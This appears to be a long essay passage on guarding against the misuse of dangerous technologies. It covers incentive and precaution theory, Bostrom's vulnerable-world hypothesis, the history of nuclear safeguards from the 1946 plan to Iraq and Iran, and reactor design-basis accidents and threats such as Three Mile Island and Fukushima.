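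*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the design with ten centres over 18 weeks and followed individual families. Lateness rose again when the fine began, and it rose most among families who had often been late before. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found the opposite in a survey experiment, *Is a Fine Still a Price*. Online participants who read a description of the day-care situation expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way the crowding-out explanation predicts. People may predict their own behaviour badly, so this is weaker evidence than the field studies about what parents do. But lateness also fell in a French city that fined late parents, unlike in Haifa. The city's fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, officials stressed the burden on staff, and the city could exclude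 a child as a last resort. If Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is right, the threat of exclusion may have mattered most, because the fine was no longer the worst that could happen.

Even an effect as large as the one in Haifa, where late pick-ups roughly doubled after parents were fined, would not overturn the case for the tight rule in the example. If a tight rule doubled the share of bad officials from 3 to 6 per cent, it would yield 4.1, still more than the loose rule's 3.7. The loose rule would do better only if crowding out were much stronger or the two rules had similar yields to begin with. How parents react to a small fine is also a poor guide to how a nuclear inspector reacts to an audit.

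### Can partly honest officials be enough?

Geoffrey Brennan later changed his mind about the method he had defended with Buchanan. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (2000), he called it "unduly restrictive" and sided with Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in another Federalist essay that assuming everyone is corrupt is almost as great an error as assuming everyone is upright.

Brennan supported this with a game in which one person decides whether to trust another. If she does not, both get 0. If she does and he keeps his promise, both get 2. If he cheats, he gets 3 and she loses 1. With no court, she gains on average from trusting only if more than a third of people are trustworthy. Brennan then added a judge, drawn at random from the same population, whom only a cheated player can call in. An honest judge makes the cheater pay what he promised. A dishonest judge decides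 at random and takes money from both sides.

If a dishonest judge would take 3.5 from the victim, she will still go to court as long as more than 40 per cent of people are trustworthy. A would-be cheat knows this, and he has reason to fear both the honest judge, who will make him pay, and the dishonest one, who will rob him. So he keeps his promise, and nobody uses the court. If the dishonest judge can take 8.5, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. Brennan suggested that a right of appeal would limit how much a dishonest judge takes, because he would lose the money if he provoked an appeal.

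The judge in this game cannot act until someone complains, and Brennan conceded that he could not satisfactorily explain who would enforce that limit. He also conceded that honest people might not stay honest when faced with a judge's larger temptations. Dangerous technologies add a further difficulty, because the victims of a poisoning in a station cannot go to court afterwards as a cheated trader can. An institution that must prevent such an attack has to start searching before anyone complains, so it lacks the safeguard on which Brennan's result depends.

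### Precautions against abuse have risks of their own

Vermeule argues that a rule meant to prevent abuse of power may be futile, because officials will ignore it when they most want to break it. It may put some other good at risk, or make the abuse itself more likely. It may also be unnecessary, if courts can deal with abuses after they occur.

Hamilton used several of these arguments against people who wanted to ban a standing army in peacetime in the new United States. They feared that rulers would turn the army on the people. Hamilton replied that governments would break the ban in a crisis, pointing out that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already needed troops to put down insurrections. He argued that a country that obeyed the ban would be open to invasion, and that an invader could destroy liberty as thoroughly as a domestic tyrant. He also warned that if fear of a national army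 led Americans to reject the constitution, the separate states would arm against one another and drift towards monarchy.

Vermeule concludes that designers should weigh all these risks together. He calls this the "mature position", a term he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. On this view, a precaution is worth taking when it removes more risk than it creates. A designer may still choose a strict rule for a particular power after weighing the risks, but shouldn't start by presuming that strict rules are better.

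Some defenders of precaution reply that officials weigh risks badly, particularly risks that come from their own power, so a blunt rule corrects a known bias. Vermeule answers that biases run in every direction. A legislature that fears tyranny may neglect invasion. This is a fair answer to a general presumption, though it does not show that the biases cancel out in any given case. His approach also requires estimating how likely each danger is, so it settles little when people disagree about those estimates. Remedies after the event can work for harms like an illegal tax, which a court can refund, but not for the release of a virus.

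### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes worst-case reasoning about the public to an extreme. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which are beneficial, or grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global cooperation problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

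Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation would happen | Illustration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few individuals can easily cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from common materials | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states can cause it and have reason to | Arsenals that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | A much more severe form of global warming | Global governance |
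| 0 | Inventors cause it by accident, through a hidden danger | A weapons test that sets the atmosphere alight | Slower and more careful research, agreed between rivals |

The remedies differ because the people who cause the harm differ. Type 1 is like the poisoner's case, except that none of the ingredients is rare. When the materials are common and the recipe is public, no seller can prevent an attack by refusing a sale, so the only option left is to watch people. That surveillance would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon and would succeed unless stopped. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, eight attacks would still succeed.

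Bostrom illustrates what policing of this kind might involve with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that records sound and video, and software passes suspicious recordings to human monitors. He chose this as a disturbing example and does not claim that governments should build it now. He acknowledges that surveillance and global governance could both produce or entrench a tyranny. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen them, but that other reasons might outweigh it.

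His argument for policing requires designers to assume the worst about 800 people among the public, but the monitors come from the same public. If the system needed ten million monitors and 3 per cent were bad, 300,000 bad officials would have access to other people's lives. Farrant's question about who enforces the rules becomes harder to answer as the power grows. Hume and Madison relied on many officials with separate ambitions to obstruct one another, so replacing most of the monitors with software would remove many of the people who could refuse an order, and could concentrate power in whoever controlled the software.

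Critics have also questioned which threats institutions should address. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that growing complexity can make a civilisation fragile without any single devastating invention. Policing individuals would do little to reduce that fragility, but spare capacity and independent backup systems might help. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small group of scholars has chosen which catastrophes to study and how to define them. They want wider democratic deliberation, partly because drastic remedies such as mass surveillance can also be catastrophic.

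The case for universal surveillance depends heavily on whether defences can keep pace with dangerous inventions. Bostrom himself recommends developing protective technologies ahead of harmful ones. If that works often enough, the case weakens, though a single exception would be enough for a type 1 disaster. Nobody has yet invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default, but that is only weak evidence that none is possible.

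### When officials declare an emergency

*Security*, a 1998 book by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitisation theory, which treats calling something a security threat as a political act. A leader declares that a danger threatens the survival of the state or something else of value, and asks for measures outside ordinary politics. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can use secrecy, suspend normal procedures or override rights in ways that people would otherwise resist. Whether or not the danger is real, the theorists ask who made the claim, who accepted it and which rules it allowed the leader to break. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can dispute them.

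An analyst's threat model can describe the worst physically possible attack without predicting that it will happen, but a minister who quotes it to win new powers may not mention that the attack is only a possibility. The constraints on those powers may then fail. Vermeule reports that American judges, fearing the consequences of blocking the government in a crisis, have often found clear legal authority for emergency measures in statutes that were far from clear.

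The theory is less helpful for deciding what a government should do when the threat is real. Refusing all emergency powers also has risks. Hamilton argued that leaders whose constitution denies them necessary powers will seize them, and may take more than the danger requires.

One compromise is to make emergency powers expire. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that the legislature should have to renew them by ever larger majorities, so that a small minority could eventually end them. Vermeule objects that legislators might then grant the powers too easily, because they would expect the next vote to be harder to win. His objection is weaker if the powers lapse and stronger if each renewal comes with a new warning that the threat has grown.

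## How did nuclear safeguards fare against secret weapons programmes?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections by which an outside body tries to find out whether a state is using its nuclear industry to make weapons. Their designers had to assume, much as Hume did of politicians, that a government might break its promises. Several have since done so and hidden their weapons work from inspectors. In 2003, by contrast, inspectors in Iraq reported that they had found no nuclear weapons programme, but governments that were sure one existed went to war.

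### The plan of 1946

Five consultants to the US State Department set out the first design in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The text became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired their board.

The threat the consultants had in mind was a government that promised to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes and then turned its plants to making bombs. Most of the work is the same for both, so other states would have little to rely on except that government's word. The consultants first considered inspection, but unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. Guarding against diversion at a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium that bombs need, would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who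 would have to question staff as well as read instruments. Few good scientists would want a career in policing. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the technology and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work of its own.

The consultants therefore split atomic energy into dangerous and safe activities. Mining uranium and thorium, producing plutonium or concentrated uranium-235 in quantity, and developing weapons were dangerous, and only an international Atomic Development Authority would own and run them. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work with radioactive materials. The scheme relied on uranium as a chokepoint, since no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction.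 The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly harder if explosives could be made from clay or iron.

International ownership would also make the inspector's job easier. If nations ran their own mines, an inspector would have to work out what each government meant to do with the ore. Under the plan, any mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner said about it. The consultants wanted such danger signals to come early enough for other states to act, but they did not claim that the plan would make bombs impossible. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead.

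One of their scientific judgements soon looked too confident. They thought nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. The chokepoint survived because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it.

Their hopes for "denatured" fuel fared worse. Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which chemical methods cannot remove. The consultants thought this might let nations run more reactors safely. Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists warned against relying on it alone, in a statement printed in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). A state would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but the delay could be only months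 if it already had the plants. Denaturing proved even less effective for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, and inspectors now treat almost all plutonium as usable in a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept international control of the dangerous activities but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls, with the veto kept. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the UN commission considering the plan approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland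 abstaining, but it also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Baruch's clause on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but a softer proposal would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and the plan would have opened his mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had bombs. The consultants had traced the danger to national rivalry, and their remedy required rivals to hand over their most valuable plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

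### Counting what states declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many proposals for regulating advanced AI take as a model, opened in Vienna in 1957. Member states kept their mines and reactors and the agency sent inspectors, an arrangement close to the one the consultants had thought unworkable.

Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, set out how these safeguards work. They are meant to provide timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The threat model is a government that has a civil nuclear industry, declares its material and then secretly removes some. National regulators are separately responsible for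 protecting the material from thieves and saboteurs.

On routine inspections, inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared plants. Countries with large civil industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had pressed for these limits because they feared losing commercial secrets and resented burdens that the nuclear powers escaped. The safeguards agreement also gave the IAEA the right to check that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material and provided for special inspections elsewhere, but the agency almost never used these powers to look for hidden plants.

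The core of the system is bookkeeping. For each accounting period, inspectors check a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Accounts of nuclear material rarely balance exactly, because measurements are imperfect. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing without showing up clearly in the accounts. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved it.

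In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The timeliness goal is the longest that a diversion of material should go undetected.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
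|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a store holds 30 kg of uranium-235 as highly enriched oxide, and inspectors visit on 1 March and 31 March, which meets the goal. A state that empties the store on 2 March could have bomb parts between 9 and 23 March, at least a week before the inspectors find the store empty. For the most dangerous materials, the goal allows more time between inspections than a state needs to make bomb parts, so other states would learn what had happened from a monthly visit too late to prevent it.

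Surprise visits help. If inspectors have a one in ten chance of arriving on any given day, they have a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of coming within a week and an 89 per cent chance of coming within three weeks. This daily chance requires about three visits a month to a single store, which is expensive. Cameras that send pictures to the IAEA in Vienna are cheaper, but a government can switch them off.

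Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they also set a detection probability, the chance that their checks would reveal a diversion. The agency's planners have commonly used 90 per cent as a high value and 20 per cent as a low one. If a state empties four of 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, it has taken 8 kg, one significant quantity. Inspectors who open 44 cans at random have a 91 per cent chance of finding an empty one, while those who open six have a 22 per cent chance. A state could instead take a little from every can, but precise weighing would reveal the loss.

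These probabilities apply only to the cans recorded in the books. Even a perfect count at one plant would not reveal that a government had built a second in secret.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. Inspectors went to its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check its reactor fuel. On their last routine visit, in November 1990, they found it all there.

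After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to look anywhere in the country. Inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Iraq had spent much of the programme's money on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with giant magnets. The Americans had used them at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely dropped them because they were inefficient. The consultants of 1946 had worried about inspectors who had never heard of a technology, but calutrons were well known, and hardly anyone had thought that a government would still choose them.

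Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Western intelligence agencies, which had far wider sources, had also missed much of the programme, so the allied air forces went to war with only a small part of it on their target lists.

Iraq's calutrons ran on uranium outside the declared accounts, so the IAEA could have checked those accounts perfectly and still found nothing wrong. In 1995, Iraqi officials admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 they had also prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel, enough for a single bomb. INFCIRC/153 was designed to detect exactly this kind of diversion. Bombing interrupted the preparations, and nobody knows whether the inspectors would have caught the diversion in time.

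### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members first moved up the deadline for submitting the designs of new plants. Under the original rules, a state normally had to submit a design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant was nearly complete. Since the early 1990s, under a provision known as modified Code 3.1, the agency has asked for the design as soon as a government decides to build.

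The Additional Protocol, agreed in 1997, is a model for an agreement that a state may add to its existing safeguards agreement. It extends what the state must report from its stock of nuclear material to the whole chain of activities around it, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They may wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal years later that somebody enriched uranium in the room. They still cannot go wherever they like, and they can visit many locations only if they have a question to resolve.

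In effect, the agency changed its threat model from a state that removes declared material to one that may have a parallel, hidden programme. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, the new rules led South Korea to disclose that some of its scientists had enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. That was far too little for a weapon, but the old accounts contained no sign of it.

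The protocol also allows the IAEA to draw broader conclusions. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year, and 137 of these also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. The other 45 states with comprehensive agreements had no protocol in force, and a government planning a secret plant has an obvious reason not to adopt one.

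### The weapons that were not there

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented. American officials pointed to Iraqi purchases of strong aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. They and the British government also said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to enter any site. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. He said that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and that the documents about a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the separate search for chemical and biological weapons,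 had found no stocks either, though he said that Iraq had not accounted for all it had once made. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of other banned weapons.

Whether three months of finding nothing should have changed anyone's mind depended on how good the inspectors were. Take an analyst who began with a 70 per cent belief in the programme and thought that inspectors would find a real one four times in five. After a fruitless search, the probability of a programme should fall to

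(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.32.

If the analyst expected inspectors to find only one programme in ten, the figure would barely fall, from 0.70 to 0.68. Vice President Dick Cheney held a view like this. Days before the war, he said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of missing what Saddam Hussein was doing.

Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s, when they could visit only declared buildings. The inspectors of 2003 could go anywhere, and their predecessors had spent years dismantling the country's nuclear plants, so the earlier failure was weak evidence that they would fail too. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor evidence of having done so, and some officials took the missing records as proof of concealment. If analysts count both finding weapons and not finding them as evidence of a threat, inspections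 cannot correct their mistakes.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. According to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran insists that its work has always been peaceful. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limit. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops.

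On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors, who had been making near-daily visits, left the country by the end of the month.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, shows that inspectors knew a great deal up to the strikes and little afterwards. They estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which they had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This is the basis for the estimate in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security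 Council* that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

A year later the agency could not give the stock's size, composition or location. It could not count Iran's centrifuges or tell whether enrichment had stopped. Commercial satellite images showed damaged buildings and regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. Before the strikes, Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had not yet visited. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, Iran has never told inspectors exactly where the plant is.

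Bomb damage explains only part of the inspectors' lack of access. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit. In the months before the June report, inspectors had seen only the three units of the Bushehr power station, which they visited in early June.

Even full access would no longer restore the old accounts. Inspectors can weigh what Iran shows them, but nobody measured what the bombs destroyed or buried. If 100 kg turns out to be missing, inspectors will not be able to tell from the balance equation whether it is under rubble or in a secret store. The IAEA calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. The timeliness goal for such uranium is one month, and by mid-November 2026 the gap in knowledge had reached 17 months. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, then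 reported that he could not conclude that there had been no diversion. He did not say that Iran had diverted anything, and the experience of 2003 is a reason to read his statement literally.

Talks about access have gone backwards. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November after the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which voted against, can veto any action by the council. Grossi has since proposed a gradual return to inspections. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning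 strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, replied in November that the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes.

Grossi had told the board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and his agency holds that Iran may not suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Iran's complaint still points to a weakness the designers of safeguards did not plan for. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the board's finding as the apparent start of an escalation that ended in air strikes. A government that expects inspectors' findings to be followed by air strikes has a reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide. The $20 million reward the US State Department has offered for information on Iran's nuclear work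 gives Tehran another reason to treat inspectors as possible spies. But Iran had cut back inspectors' access more than four years before the first strike, so fear of attack cannot fully explain the restrictions.

### How much did safeguards achieve?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. Safeguards helped limit the number, but it is hard to say how much.

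Safeguards have done best against the threat that INFCIRC/153 described, the diversion of declared material. No one has shown that a state built a bomb from material while it was under IAEA safeguards. This is partly because Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran did their most sensitive work at sites they had not declared. Outsiders learned of those sites through war, intelligence work or exiles, and hardly ever through routine inspection. But a secret programme takes years, because the state has to duplicate plants it may already have, without open purchases or foreign help. Iraq was still struggling with its calutrons when the 1991 Gulf War began, even though it had bomb-grade fuel under seal at Tuwaitha.

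The comparison with a world without safeguards is harder, because the states that accept inspection most readily are often those that do not want a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. West Germany and Japan did join, but they also had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons work and stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for defence. Taiwan's programme ended in 1988 after one of its nuclear scientists, who was working for the CIA, defected with the evidence. Some of the restraint in these cases was therefore due to alliances rather than inspections.

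Safeguards may have mattered more where neighbours had no common protector. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, which let each see that the other had stopped its weapons work. But elected civilians had recently replaced the generals in both countries, and they might have ended the rivalry anyway.

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors catching a cheat. In 1992, within months of the inspectors' first visits, chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. This warning came 13 years before its first nuclear test, in 2006. In between, other governments tried a deal that froze its reactors for eight years, then sanctions and more talks, but none of them was willing to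 risk a war on the Korean peninsula.

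## Who decides which threats a nuclear plant must withstand?

Safeguards inspectors watch for governments that take material from their own plants. The companies that run the plants must protect them against accidents and against anyone else who might steal from or attack them, under the supervision of national regulators. No company can prepare for everything, so the regulator sets a design basis, which defines the accidents and attacks the operator must be able to withstand. For anything beyond it, the public relies on the army, the police and the emergency services, or on luck. The imaginary dam has a similar limit, because engineers build its spillway for a flood of a stated size.

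### The largest accident that seemed credible

In the 1950s American regulators began to require that nuclear plants withstand the "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought could really happen. For water-cooled reactors, they settled on a sudden and complete break in the largest cooling pipe. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so its fuel would melt unless the lost water was replaced.

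In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, based its rules for choosing reactor sites on an accident of this severity. Applicants had to assume that much of the core's radioactive material escaped into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and calculate how much would leak out. The calculated whole-body dose to a person at the site boundary could not exceed 25 rem in the first two hours. Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The commission said it used the 25 rem figure to compare designs and did not consider it an acceptable dose for the public.

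Engineers could calculate from the pipe break how much water the emergency pumps must deliver and how soon. But regulators still had to judge which accidents were credible. F. R. Farmer, a British safety specialist, objected in 1967 that there was no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. Several ordinary faults could coincide to produce an "incredible" accident, and a "credible" one might be extremely unlikely. He proposed judging all accidents by both their frequency and the size of the release, with larger releases permitted less often.

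### Small leaks and ordinary mistakes

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put numbers on this idea. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it. His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

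Suppose a reactor has a small leak once in 100 years. Its emergency pump fails one time in 1,000, and needs electricity from either of two diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 50. The fault tree gives a probability of 0.001 + (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.0014 that the pump delivers no water. If the operators then fail to find another source of water one time in ten, the event tree gives

0.01 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year,

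or about one melted core in 700,000 years. This assumes that the generators fail independently. If a maintenance mistake disables both of them one time in 100, the result is about eight times higher. As with the poisoners, multiplying averages hides the cases in which one cause defeats several barriers.

Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. The largest pipe break contributed little to this figure compared with small leaks and routine shutdowns that went wrong. A summary for the public compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary was misleading. It also noted that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the importance of small leaks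 and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later, on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the water level and reduced the flow. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

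The open valve was a small leak, and the emergency pumps could have handled it if the operators had left them running. In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made the same mistake, but that reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that regulators had concentrated on large breaks at the expense of smaller ones. Automatic equipment has to do nearly everything within seconds after a large break, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene and possibly make things worse.

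*Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2008), a report for the US Congress, credits the containment with preventing a major release of radioactivity. The NRC estimated that nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 0.1 rem. Preparing for the pipe break had therefore protected the neighbours from an accident the planners had not had in mind. Congress then required emergency plans for all plants, and the NRC requires operators to maintain sirens and hold evacuation exercises within about ten miles.

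### The wave at Fukushima

The design basis for tsunamis at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was a height above sea level. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), revised that height as methods of calculation changed.

| Date | What the figure describes | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Design height in the first permit, from a 1960 tsunami measured nearby | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Design height after a new method of calculation | 5.7 m |
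| 2008 | TEPCO's internal trial calculation | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Design height after another revision | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Height the water reached around reactors 1 to 4, which stood on ground 10 m high | about 14 to 15 m |

The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the electricity grid when the tsunami flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators and the electrical switching equipment. Three reactor cores melted, but one air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and kept reactors 5 and 6 safe.

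TEPCO's trial calculation of a 15.7 m tsunami followed a 2002 warning from a government panel of seismologists, who thought a great tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers told their managers that an offshore breakwater might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. The managers asked a professional society of civil engineers to study the calculation method and kept the plant running. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7 m figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

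Seismologists disagreed about the panel's warning, and Japanese courts later acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, ruling that they could not have been sure enough of such a wave to be required to shut the plant down. But the managers could have installed watertight doors or put a few generators on higher ground for far less than the cost of a breakwater. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, and the wave there was about 13 m high. Its owner had built it almost 15 m above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

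Past waves give engineers some evidence for choosing a design height, but a larger wave is always possible. A plant built for a wave that comes once in 1,000 years has a 4 per cent chance of meeting a larger one in 40 years.

### Choosing the attackers

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat" for attacks, which specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. It issued the first one for power plants in the late 1970s. The public version describes several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider, but the exact numbers are secret.

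In 1967, before they had a list of threats that plants must withstand, regulators decided that plants need not protect themselves against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. Officials had in mind a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. A company cannot fight a foreign air force, and defending against one is already the military's job.

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the list after terrorists exploded one under the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 and, the same year, a man drove through the gates of Three Mile Island and into one of its buildings. It revised the list again in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to include more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The commissioners said that a private security force could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and gave attacks from the air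 as an example. Their announcement, which Holt and Andrews quote, described the new list as the "largest reasonable threat" that private guards should have to face. The phrase reflects a judgement about what companies can be asked to do as well as one about attackers.

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, describes how the NRC made the 2003 revision. NRC staff used a screening method that they had begun to develop in 1999. They first discarded any capability that was already on the list, or that a foreign army was more likely to have than a terrorist group. For the rest, they asked who had used the weapon or tactic, and whether they had used it in a stable country or in a civil war. They also considered how often attackers had used it, how easily attackers could buy it, and whether the targets had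 been as well guarded as a nuclear plant.

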